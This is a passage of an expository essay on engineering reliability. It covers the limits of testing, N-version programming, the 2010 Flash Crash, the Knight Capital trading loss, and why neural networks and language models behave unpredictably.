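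Simulation has since made the number of hours less of an obstacle. If 10,000 simulators each ran 100 times faster than real time, they would complete three billion simulated hours in about four months. Littlewood and Strigini returned to the question in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and accepted that very long simulated tests had become feasible. But they pointed out that confidence then depends on the test equipment and on the program that checks each answer. Running the tests for longer will not reveal an error in either.

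In their 1993 paper, they also considered how much confidence a failure-free record should give someone with no earlier opinion of a program. After t hours without a failure, such a person should give even odds that the program will run for another t hours without one, so a perfect 1,000-hour test gives even odds of another 1,000 hours. To give even odds of a million hours after that test, an observer would essentially have to believe before the test that the program was that reliable.

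### Judging the process instead

The committee behind DO-178 had considered numerical targets for software errors but set none, because it concluded that no available method gave trustworthy enough results. The billion-hour target therefore excludes software faults. For software, regulators instead check that the manufacturer has followed the steps for the relevant level and can produce the evidence. This is called process-based assurance, where assurance means the evidence and argument that a component is safe enough for its use.

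In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini described this position as demanding a very low failure probability and then, because nobody could prove it had been achieved, accepting "some other, insufficient method of certification". By 2011 they reported that some readers considered this a caricature. Others had used the same arithmetic to defend DO-178, arguing that if nobody can measure such a rate, a standard should not claim to.

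The defence justifies leaving out the number, but it does not show that the process produces software that good. If a method has succeeded in all of n earlier projects, an observer with no other information should put the chance that it succeeds next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, that is 11/12, which leaves one chance in twelve that the next program falls short. This estimate assumes that the new project resembles the old ones and that the earlier programs really met the target. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini still found little hard evidence of how much the recommended practices help. Nobody was collecting figures on how often a property that engineers had "proved" later turned out to be false.

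They still thought the practices had some use. They favoured simple designs, small changes to programs that had already proved reliable, and separating critical functions from everything else. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) added that developers should state explicitly what they claim about a system, since no system is dependable in every respect and under all conditions.

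Another approach is to require less reliability from the software. British nuclear guidelines barred anyone from assuming that safety software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant needed separate protection as well. By the same arithmetic, about 30,000 realistic trials without a failure would support that figure, which is a feasible test. This approach works for a shutdown system that acts only in emergencies. An aircraft's flight controls have to work throughout the flight, and switching the aircraft off would not make it safe.

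### Twenty-seven versions of one program

If nobody can show that one program is reliable enough, using three might be better. The two guidance units on Ariane 5 failed together because they ran the same code. In N-version programming, separate teams instead write a program each from the same specification. All the programs run at once, and the system uses the majority answer.

If three versions of a program fail independently, the system should fail far less often than any one of them. Suppose each version's chance of failing on a given run, p, is one in a million. The chance that at least two fail on the same run is then about 3p², or three in a trillion. Butler and Finelli calculate that, at one run a second, the system would fail about once in 100 million hours. If the failures are not independent, they can only say that the chance of failure in any hour is between zero and about 1%.

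In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They gave 27 students at two universities the same specification for part of a hypothetical missile defence system. The program had to examine radar points, check 15 geometric conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students wrote their programs separately in Pascal, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million more cases and compared every result with the output of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

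The programs were good individually. Six never failed, and 23 gave fully correct results in more than 99.9% of cases. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that two or more would have failed together in about 127 cases if they had failed independently. Knight and Leveson counted 1,255 such cases, including two in which eight programs failed at once.

Programs from different universities shared faults too, so the students had made the same mistakes independently rather than by copying. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case.

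Failures can coincide even without shared mistakes if some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 99% of inputs never cause trouble, while on the other 1% each version has a separate 10% chance of failing. Each version then fails on one input in 1,000. If failures were independent across all inputs, two given versions would fail together on one input in a million. In this example they fail together on one in 10,000, a hundred times as often.

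Critics could object to the experiment because the programmers were students and their programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines. Shape of Code notes that later experiments with people had much lower error rates. But the program by the most experienced real-time programmer in the group also shared several faults with others, and Knight and Leveson argued that a real project would duplicate only small, critical pieces of code. They limited their conclusion to the one problem they had tested. Without claiming that using several versions was useless, they concluded that such a system might be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts.

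In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents instead of students. They used 23 language models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the 200 tests. In a million cases, two or more programs failed together 429 times, against 115 expected. Many of the faulty programs calculated the circle through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle containing them, which is sometimes different. Changing the model or the programming language did not eliminate these shared failures.

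Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. But one very bad program accounts for more than half of the single-program average. Some groups failed 419 times, because a majority of their members failed on the same inputs.

Redundant programs can therefore reduce failures, but engineers cannot calculate the benefit by multiplying the failure rates together. They also cannot easily check whether very reliable programs fail independently. Butler and Finelli give the example of versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million hours. A 100-year test would probably show no joint failures, so the testers might conclude that the versions were independent and believe the system to be hundreds of times more reliable than it was.

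Some designs use a second program only to detect trouble. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps on the wings, and the system disconnected itself if they disagreed by too much for too long. The pilots could still land safely without it. This method works without determining which program is right, but it misses faults that make both programs wrong in the same way.

### Has certified software ever crashed an airliner?

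Levy and Perl (2026) write in *Bounding the Black Box* that no recorded crash of a commercial aircraft was caused by a failure in software developed and certified under DO-178. They use this record to argue for similar certification of AI systems.

At the 2022 level of risk, a person who took one flight every day would go about 25,000 years on average before a fatal accident, according to the National Academies committee. That figure covers every cause, so software cannot be killing many airline passengers. But DO-178 is only one reason flying is so safe, along with pilots, mechanical backups and redundant computers. Even if certified software had flown a billion hours without causing a crash, the formula for testing would rule out only a rate above three crashes per billion hours. That rate would be an average over many programs, most of them already improved in service, so it would be weak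 evidence about a new one.

The claim also depends on what counts as a software failure. Code can depart from its requirements, as the alarm without brackets does. Dupuy and Leveson found a real example in the satellite software, where a programmer had entered a threshold a thousand times too large. Reviews, tests and coverage are good at finding such mistakes but can miss some. In August 2005 a Boeing 777 pitched up sharply after leaving Perth, Australia, because a software error allowed a certified navigation unit to use an accelerometer that had failed years earlier. The crew recovered and landed safely.

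Code can also meet requirements that are wrong. In September 1993 an Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw on a wet runway with a tailwind. Its software was designed to prevent the thrust reversers and wing spoilers from deploying in flight, so it did not let them deploy until it detected signs that the aircraft was on the ground, such as weight on both main landing gear legs. The aircraft touched down on one leg, and the other was not firmly down until about nine seconds later. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway, and two people died. Investigators mainly blamed the crew's decisions but also cited the design that had delayed the braking. The software had done what its designers specified, as did the software involved in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019.

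The claim appears to hold, at least for crashes, if only the first kind of mistake counts as a software failure, but not if the second kind counts too. A mathematical proof can show only that code matches a formal description, so it would not have helped at Warsaw, where the description was the problem. The braking logic would also have passed tests written from the requirements, even with full MC/DC.

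## 2010 to 2012: Automated trading fails twice

Stock trading had no equivalent of DO-178. Brokers and trading firms wrote their own programs and could deploy a new version within days. By 2010 these programs carried out most trading in the United States. On 6 May 2010 share prices collapsed and recovered within about 20 minutes, and investigators still disagree about why. On 1 August 2012 the broker Knight Capital lost over $460 million because of old code on one server.

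### The path of an order

A pension fund that wants to sell 50,000 shares might send the order to a broker. The broker's router, a program that decides where and when to trade, splits this "parent" order into smaller "child" orders. It can send them to about a dozen US exchanges, which trade the same stocks, or to private venues that do not display their prices.

At each exchange, a matching program keeps an order book, which lists the bids (offers to buy) and offers to sell at each price. If the best bids are for 500 shares at $20.00 and 500 at $19.99, an order to sell 1,000 shares at whatever price is available uses up both. If there are few bids below $19.99, a slightly larger order can push the price down a long way. Traders call a market liquid when it can absorb large orders without such a drop.

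Many of the bids come from market makers, firms that offer both to buy and to sell and earn the small difference between the two prices. They try not to hold shares for long, so a market maker that buys from the pension fund still has to find another buyer.

By 2010 most of this work took microseconds. That June, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share trading, held a roundtable where the opening speaker said that high-frequency traders accounted for at least half of all volume by some estimates. These are firms whose programs trade very frequently with the firm's own money. Better figures came from the investigation of the May crash. *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (Berman, 2010), a speech by an SEC official, reports that 17 such firms accounted for 40% to 50% of the dollar volume in shares that day, about the same as on the days around it.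 Slower investors' orders also passed through brokers' routers, so the automated share was higher still.

### The Flash Crash

Markets were already falling on 6 May 2010 because of bad economic news from Europe. At 2:32 p.m. the mutual fund company Waddell & Reed began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth $4.1 billion, to protect the shares it held against a further fall. The E-mini is a future on the S&P 500 share index and trades only on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). The main official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the SEC and the futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC).

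The fund used a program set to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. According to Financial Planning's *Algorithm Set Off Flash Crash*, a trader picked it from a pull-down menu, and such programs can also take price and time into account. A large seller disturbs the market less by selling more when others are trading heavily, but this works only if high volume means there are plenty of buyers. On 6 May much of the volume came from high-frequency traders passing the same contracts back and forth. The regulators' staff found that in one 14-second stretch these firms traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings.

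Invented numbers show how this can feed on itself. Suppose other investors trade 10,000 contracts a minute. If each contract the program sells goes straight to a buyer who keeps it, the program's sales level off at about 989 a minute. Now suppose fast traders pass each contract on, so that it changes hands ten times within the minute. The first 900 contracts then add 9,000 to the volume, and the program responds by selling more:

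| Minute | Sold, if each contract trades once | Total volume | Sold, if each contract trades ten times | Total volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 10,900 | 900 | 19,000 |
| 2 | 981 | 10,981 | 1,710 | 27,100 |
| 3 | 988 | 10,988 | 2,439 | 34,390 |
| 4 | 989 | 10,989 | 3,095 | 40,951 |
| 5 | 989 | 10,989 | 3,686 | 46,856 |

The program takes 76 minutes to sell 75,000 contracts in the first case and 16 minutes in the second. If each contract it sold were traded m times, each sale would lead the program to sell another 0.09 × m contracts the next minute. Above about 11 trades per contract, that number exceeds one, and sales would keep accelerating until the program ran out of contracts. The calculation doesn't include price, so a price collapse would not slow the program.

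The real sale took about 20 minutes, while one of that size might normally have taken five hours. According to Berman, the order book held bids for about 100,000 contracts that morning. By 2:40 the total had fallen to 15,000, and over the next four minutes or so it fell to about 1,000. The bids closest to the current price had held steady for most of the day, so traders who watched only those had little warning. The E-mini lost about 5% before an automatic safeguard at the CME paused trading for five seconds at 2:45:28. The price began to rise when trading resumed, and by 2:55 it was back to where it had been before the plunge.

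The worst disruption in individual shares came after that pause. Market makers told the SEC that they had pulled back because prices were moving too fast and they had reached their own risk limits. They also could not tell whether the prices on their screens were real or the result of a data fault. At one point Procter & Gamble's shares were down 23% and, by Berman's estimate, nobody in the market would put up the $25 million that might have stopped the fall there. The shares were down 36% before they recovered.

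With the serious bids gone, some sell orders reached "stub quotes", placeholder bids of as little as a cent that market makers posted because they had to quote some price. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) reports that shares in the consulting company Accenture fell from $39.98 to one cent in three minutes and were back at $39.51 a minute later. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from the shares' 2:40 prices.

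### Rival explanations

The day after the regulators' staff published their findings, CME Group (2010), which owns the Chicago exchange, pointed out that the fund's contracts made up only 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume. They accounted for under 5% of sales during the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall, and the fund sold more than half of them while prices were rising. CME had an interest in defending its own market, but nobody has disputed these figures, and Berman acknowledged that the sales did not closely match the price moves. He argued that the order changed how other traders behaved, and that this effect took a few minutes to spread.

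A program's small share of trading volume doesn't show whether its effect was large or small. In the invented example, the program accounts for under 8% of trading in the fifth minute, but without it the volume would be 10,000 contracts instead of nearly 47,000.

A harder objection is that big sales are routine. Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters* notes that firms like Waddell & Reed may make dozens or hundreds of similar trades a year without trouble. So the sale can't have been enough to cause the crash on its own, and the official account also relies on the market already being nervous and thin.

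According to Euromoney's *Securities trading*, Eric Hunsader, head of the market-data firm Nanex, instead blamed a trader who bought 3,000 of the fund's contracts and resold them all within 50 milliseconds. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, the economist Bart Yueshen describes research with Albert Menkveld which found that arbitrage between markets had broken down before the crash, and that the stocks where it failed first also crashed first. They estimate that the fund lost between $98.6 million and $229.8 million by selling futures too cheaply, which makes it look more like a victim. Yueshen thinks the true cause is still not understood.

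In April 2015, the CFTC accused Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader in London, of contributing to the crash by "spoofing", which means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them (CFTC, 2015). Sarao's program allegedly placed four to six very large sell orders at once and moved them with the market to keep them at least three or four price levels away from the best offer. Other traders could see the orders but were unlikely to buy from them. On 6 May the program ran for over two hours before the plunge, with close to $200 million of apparent selling.

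Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016 and, according to CFTC (2016), admitted manipulating the E-mini that day. The judge sentenced him to a year of home detention. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) said only that the bogus trades may have contributed to the crash.

Sarao's plea is good evidence of spoofing but poor evidence about the crash, since he could know no better than anyone else what his orders had set off. Aldrich and colleagues tested the link between the orders and the crash using a record of every change to the order book, timed in milliseconds. Sell orders had piled up far from the current price, but such imbalances had almost no relationship with later price movements. They concluded that Sarao was highly unlikely to have caused the crash and that the regulators' original account fitted the data, but they could not rule out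 that some trading program had reacted to the distant orders.

It is hard to establish what caused the crash of 6 May. AT&T's engineers could reproduce their 1990 failure in a laboratory, but nobody can rerun 6 May without the fund's sale or without Sarao, and researchers have never seen most of the trading programs involved. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, who had records of every E-mini trade, found that high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern when prices fell. If their programs behaved as they did on any other day, they did not malfunction. Several conditions may each have been necessary, and calling one of them "the cause" is partly a judgment about which one should have been different.

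### Knight Capital

Knight handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 the New York Stock Exchange was due to start a program for small investors' orders, and Knight had updated its router to take part. This account comes from the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

The router still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg sent out child orders until the parent order was full, and it kept count of the shares so that it knew when to stop. A simplified version in Python would be:

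```
filled = 0
while filled < order_size:
    filled = filled + send_child_order()
```

In 2005 programmers moved the counting to an earlier point in the router's code and did not retest Power Peg. In effect, that left:

```
filled = 0
while filled < order_size:
    send_child_order()
```

Here `filled` stays at zero, so the loop never ends. This did no harm as long as nothing called the function. An avionics reviewer tracing code back to requirements would still have objected to Power Peg, because it no longer served any requirement.

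For the 2012 update, programmers reused a flag (a yes-or-no marker on an order) that had once switched on Power Peg. The flag would now switch on the new function, and they meant to delete Power Peg. From 27 July, technicians copied the new code to the router's servers in stages, but one technician missed the eighth server. Knight did not require a second person to check the work.

At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system began sending emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, staff did not usually review them, and nobody acted on them.

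After the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg. Another part of Knight's system registered that the customers' orders had been filled, but it did not pass this on to the router, which kept trading. Senior staff could see a huge position building up in one account, but that account collected trades from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where the position was coming from.

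Technicians then removed the new code from the seven working servers. Going back to the previous program had been safe for AT&T in 1990, but Knight's previous program contained the fault, so all eight servers now had it.

In 45 minutes the router turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares that it did not own and would have to buy back. Getting out of these positions cost more than $460 million. The trades also affected other investors. In 37 stocks, the price moved by over 10% while Knight accounted for more than half the trading.

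### A defect and an interaction

The SEC could identify exactly what went wrong at Knight, along with small steps that might have prevented the loss, such as a second check of the servers, a retest in 2005 or a system that treated the emails as warnings. Knight's failure also took a chain of mistakes, but they all happened inside one firm, which could have inspected and fixed everything involved.

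No firm was in that position on 6 May 2010. A test of the fund's program would have shown it selling 9% of recent volume, as specified. Like the Airbus's braking logic at Warsaw, the program met a requirement that worked in ordinary conditions and failed badly in others. The danger came from the responses of other firms' programs, which the fund could not have tested. Portfolio insurers had run into a similar problem in 1987, though it developed more slowly.

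The fund's program and Knight's router both followed fixed rules that were not learned from data. Investigators studying the events of 6 May already lacked the rules that most of the firms were using. With trading programs that learn, they would also have to reconstruct what each program had learned.

### What the limits would have stopped

Regulators relied mainly on limits on orders and prices that apply regardless of what caused the problem. They did not try to make every trading program correct.

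In November 2010 the SEC adopted the market access rule, which requires brokers connected to an exchange to check orders automatically before sending them. The checks must block any order that would take a customer or the firm past a preset financial limit, or that looks like an error or a duplicate. The broker's chief executive must certify the controls every year.

The rule was therefore already in force when Knight failed. Knight had checks on orders entering its router but too few on orders leaving it. The account that accumulated the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not stop trading. Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so a working limit would have stopped trading almost at once. Knight's compliance staff had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without asking what would happen if the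 router malfunctioned. The company paid a $12 million penalty in the first case brought under the rule (SEC, 2013).

The other limits apply to the market itself. From June 2010, exchanges paused trading for five minutes in any S&P 500 stock that moved 10% within five minutes, and they soon extended the rule to more stocks. In 2013 they began replacing these circuit breakers with "limit up-limit down" price bands. Most large stocks may now trade only within 5% of their average price over the previous five minutes, and if a stock stays stuck at the edge of its band for 15 seconds, trading in it pauses. A separate breaker, created after the 1987 crash, halts all US share trading. Under the 2010 rules, only a 20% fall in the Dow Jones index could trigger it after 2:30 p.m., but in the Flash Crash the index was down about 9% at its lowest. Since 2013, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 has been enough at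 that time of day.

| Limit | Flash Crash | Knight Capital |
|---|---|---|
| Checks before an order leaves the broker | Little effect, because the fund's orders were legitimate and individually small | Would have stopped it within seconds, if Knight had connected them to the router |
| Pause or price band for one stock | Would have prevented one-cent trades, but not the first fall in the E-mini | Would have capped the price swings while the router kept trading |
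| Market-wide halt at 7% | Would have acted, but late in the fall | No effect, because the market as a whole did not fall far enough |

Berman said that price bands treat the symptom and not necessarily the cause. The CME's five-second pause may not have ended the plunge in 2010, although many people credit it. Aldrich and colleagues found that reports of trades in a large index fund had been reaching the public feed with growing delays of up to 90 seconds. Prices began to recover just after the feed started labeling these reports as delayed, at almost the same moment as the pause, and the researchers could not separate the two effects.

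A shared limit has an advantage over firms' private ones because it pauses trading for everyone at once. All firms get time to check whether the prices are real, and none has to trade while others have withdrawn. On 6 May, each market maker's own safeguards took effect at a different moment, and every firm that stopped trading to protect itself left fewer bids for the rest.

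## 2013 to 2026: Why the behaviour of learned components is hard to predict

A component is predictable if an engineer can say beforehand what it will do with an untried input. The fund's selling program in 2010 was predictable because anyone who knew its rule and the trading volume could work out its next order. A neural network with fixed parameters can be just as deterministic as that program, but it is usually far less predictable.

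Between 2013 and 2020, researchers described several reasons why learned components are hard to predict, none of which depends on randomness when the network runs. Language models have since added another problem, because the same prompt can produce different answers even with random sampling switched off.

### Examples instead of a specification

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) observed that engineers need machine learning exactly when they cannot express the behaviour they want in code without relying on data. The training examples then serve as the specification. The National Academies committee concludes that such a specification will always be incomplete, because nobody can collect an example of every possible input. For example, a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 values, each with 256 possible levels, so the number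 of possible images has about 24,000 digits.

For images outside the training set, engineers rely on smoothness, the assumption that an input between two training examples will get an answer between theirs. European aviation guidance, which Zietsman quotes, calls the resulting link between requirements and implementation "statistical rather than deterministic".

Parnas complained in 1985 that nobody could infer what a program would do between two tested points. Neural networks consist mostly of sums and simple continuous functions, so a small enough change to the input makes only a small change to the score. This ought to make them easier to predict between tested points, but nobody knows in advance how small the change must be.

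By 2026 developers could give language models some requirements as written instructions. But whether a model follows an instruction depends on its training, so developers still have to test whether it does.

### Small changes that flip the answer

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues took images that a network had classified correctly and searched for the smallest change to the pixels that would make the network misclassify them. They found one for every image they tried. On handwritten digits, changes of about 6% of the brightness range reduced the network's accuracy to zero, though a person could still read the digits easily. Random noise about 16 times as strong made the digits hardly readable, yet the network still classified half of them correctly. The researchers called the altered images adversarial examples. Other networks, including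 some trained on different images, also misclassified some of them.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed that even a single weighted sum has this weakness if it has enough inputs. Suppose an alarm adds up 10,000 pixel values between 0 and 1, each multiplied by a weight, and sounds when the total score is above zero. The weights have an average size of 0.05, some positive and some negative. An attacker changes every pixel by 0.01, which is two or three brightness levels out of 256. The attacker darkens the pixels with positive weights and brightens the rest, so that every change lowers the score:

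change in score = 0.01 × 0.05 × 10,000 = 5

An image that scored 2 now scores −3, so its alarm probability falls from 88% to 5%. The change to each pixel is too small to see, but 10,000 tiny effects on the score have added up.

If the attacker had instead brightened or darkened each pixel at random, most of the effects would have cancelled out. With weights of similar size, the score would typically change by about 0.05, a hundredth as much. Tests with random noise can therefore miss the problem almost completely.

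Goodfellow and colleagues used the same reasoning to attack real networks in one step. One network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The argument proves that a large number of inputs is enough to create the weakness, but it may not explain the weakness in deep networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that these networks are unusually non-linear in exactly the directions that produce adversarial examples.

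Training on adversarial examples reduced the error rate on altered digits from 89.4% to 17.9% in the 2014 experiments. Progress since then has been slow, and in 2025 the National Academies committee reported that networks had not got much above 70% accuracy under attack on RobustBench, a standard test. Mathematical proofs can rule out some attacks, though mostly on smaller networks.

Adversarial examples matter most where somebody has a reason to look for them, as an enemy or a rival trader might. They are rare among the images a camera happens to take. Kästner's chapter *Safety* points out that the relevant changes for accidents are ordinary ones, such as fog, a tilted sign or an ageing sensor, which engineers can test for if they think of them. The chapter adds that no useful classifier can be robust everywhere, because some inputs always lie next to the boundary between two answers.

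### Equal scores, different behaviour

The altitude classifier had no training examples between 470 and 510 feet, so a threshold anywhere in that gap would have classified every example correctly. Training set the threshold at 490 feet, but a different starting point might have led to 480 or 505. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call this underspecification, meaning that many different solutions do equally well on the training data and the usual test, so the choice among them is arbitrary.

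To show that this happens in practice, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. The copies had the same design and training data and differed only in the random seed, a number that determines such things as the starting parameters. The researchers tested them on ordinary photographs, on distorted versions of those photographs, and on ObjectNet, a collection that shows familiar objects in unusual settings and positions. They did the same with 30 copies of BiT, a larger network that had first trained on a far bigger collection of images. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets, in percentage points:

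| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

On ordinary photographs, the 50 copies of ResNet-50 were almost equally accurate, though any two of them disagreed on about 16% of the images. On pixelated images, their scores varied more than 20 times as much. If those scores follow a bell curve, the best and worst copies were about ten points apart. A developer could not have found the best copy for pixelated images by picking the one with the highest score on ordinary photographs, because the two scores were almost unrelated.

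The researchers saw the same effect in a network designed to detect diabetic eye disease. Ten versions trained with different random seeds performed similarly on the usual test but differed more on images from a type of camera not used for the training data. How well the network worked in a clinic with that camera would have depended on the seed.

Larger networks have improved average performance. BiT did much better than ResNet-50 on every test, but its copies differed more than ResNet-50's when the contrast changed. D'Amour and colleagues recommended testing directly for each behaviour that the application needs. A developer who trains one network and ships that same network to everyone need test it only once, but has to repeat the tests after retraining, which arbitrarily selects a new network.

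### Conditions that training did not cover

Underspecification explains why two similar networks can fail differently in a new setting. Often all of them do badly there, as ResNet-50 did on ObjectNet, because of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. The National Academies committee describes three ways this arises. The training data may leave out some of the conditions in which the system will work. Developers may have trained the system in a simulator that differs from the real world. Cases that were rare in training may also become common, as when a hospital that treats mainly veterans buys a system trained on a university hospital's patients. Training lowers the overall error rate partly by favouring common cases over rare ones, so errors increase when the rare cases become more common.

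A network may also learn the wrong clue. The committee mentions a system for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background to identify bears. It could score well as long as the test photographs came from the same source as the training photographs.

As a precaution, developers can define an operational design domain, the range of conditions in which a system is meant to work, and switch the system off outside it. A driver-assistance system might work only on motorways, in daylight and in good weather. But the car may need a camera and another learned component to recognise fog, and that component makes mistakes too. Detecting unfamiliar objects is harder still, because a network learns only the features it needs to separate the categories in its training data. If a new object differs from the familiar ones only in other features, the network may not detect the difference.

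Training on larger and more varied collections of data has helped the most. BiT, which was trained this way, was right twice as often as ResNet-50 on ObjectNet, but its 52% was still far below its score on ordinary photographs. More data covers more conditions, but the committee sees no guarantee that it covers every kind of variation a system will meet.

### Changing anything changes everything

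Sculley and colleagues, who maintained machine-learning systems at Google, described a problem that appears after a system is in service. They called it entanglement and summed it up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". A learned component mixes all its inputs together, so if engineers add, remove or alter an input, retraining may change the weight of every other input.

Even repairing a sensor can make a learned component less accurate. Suppose an altimeter reads 20 feet low, so that an aircraft at 500 feet shows 480. An altitude classifier trained with correct labels would learn to compensate by sounding the alarm at readings below 480. If a technician then fixes the altimeter without telling anyone, the alarm will stay silent between 480 and 500 feet. The hand-written rule, which compares the reading with 500, would become more accurate after the same repair.

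Sculley and colleagues suggested that engineers keep a frozen copy of any input that other people might change, and watch for sudden shifts in a model's output. The frozen copy gradually goes out of date, though. Suppliers of language models now often sell versions fixed at a given date, which customers can keep using for a time. These are useful because a model's behaviour can change considerably between versions. *PromptResponse* (2026) cites research by Chen and colleagues in which GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51% between March and June 2023. Staying on a fixed version delays such changes, but the customer has to test again when the supplier retires it.

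### One prompt, many answers

A setting called temperature controls how randomly a program picks each word from a language model's predictions. At temperature zero, the program always picks the most probable word. Even then, it often gives different answers to the same prompt, partly because of rounding in the model's calculations.

Many systems store numbers in a 16-bit format called BF16, which can represent 1 and 1.0078 but nothing in between. Sums have to be rounded to fit the format, so the order of addition can change the result. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives a sum that rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 gives another that rounds down to 1.

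The order changes because a server handles several customers' requests together, in a batch. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that the program splits long sums into pieces differently for different batch sizes. The AI company Thinking Machines Lab, quoted by Willison (2025), found that the main cause was the changing load on the server. Many engineers had blamed the parallel processors inside graphics chips for finishing in an unpredictable order, but the company found that other kinds of processor have the same problem.

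A tiny difference usually has no effect unless two words are almost tied. In one case from Yuan and colleagues, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another configuration, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. Once the program picks a different word, everything after it can change, because the model bases each prediction on the text so far.

Thinking Machines Lab ran one prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers, according to *GYROval* (2026). LMSYS ran a smaller model 50 times on each of several prompts and got between 1 and 18 different answers per prompt. Yuan and colleagues tested 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. One model's score on a 30-problem mathematics contest had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points, which is fewer than three problems. On a 500-problem test, the standard deviation was 1 point.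 The variation almost disappeared with 32-bit numbers.

Overall scores can therefore be steady while individual answers vary. In *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026), total scores on a project management test moved by only 0.2 to 1.6 points between runs. Steady totals are useful for comparing models, but less useful to an engineer who needs a particular answer to be right or wants to reproduce a failure. The server may still be strictly deterministic, because its full input includes all the other requests in the batch, but a customer cannot see or resend those requests.

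Both groups solved the problem by replacing the parts of the program whose arithmetic depended on batch size, after which every run of a prompt gave the same answer. LMSYS measured an average slowdown of 34%, down from about 62% in Thinking Machines Lab's first version. Gond, Kamath and colleagues object in *LLM-42* that this method slows all requests, even if only a few need identical answers, and propose an alternative. Customers of a hosted service generally cannot turn on either method, and some cannot even turn off the random sampling. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) found in June 2026 that services for certain reasoning models rejected or ignored the temperature setting.

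A server with this fix would still be unpredictable. It would give the same answer to the same prompt, but a slight change of wording could change the answer.

### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), published by researchers at Google on 24 November, presents a test that measures both kinds of variation together. It has 544 questions that most people can answer easily, in groups of four close variants. One question shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. Fifty-two of the questions test whether a model follows strict instructions, for example about format.

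The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. They averaged 85.8% on a stricter measure that requires consistently correct answers across repeated attempts and variants. The best model on that measure scored 92.4% and came from one of Google's rivals (Rojas, 2026, *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*). The top five could solve every group of questions at least once in four tries, so they had the ability to answer them.

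Part of the drop occurs because each additional try is another chance to fail. If a component is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time. Single-try scores don't measure this, and control software may have to be right thousands of times a day.

The exam concentrates on known weaknesses, because the researchers kept only starting questions that at least one of five models had got wrong in at least one of four attempts. The results therefore do not give an error rate for everyday use. About 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, where letting models reason for longer helped much less than with text. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress over the previous six months.

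A model can also be consistently wrong. *EarthRecord* (2026) put 226 questions about satellite images to 12 models three times each. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was right all three times on 193 questions, right once or twice on 13 and wrong every time on 20. Asking again would have exposed the errors on the 13 questions but not on the 20. A much weaker model, GPT-6 Luna, was right on some attempts and wrong on others for 100 questions.

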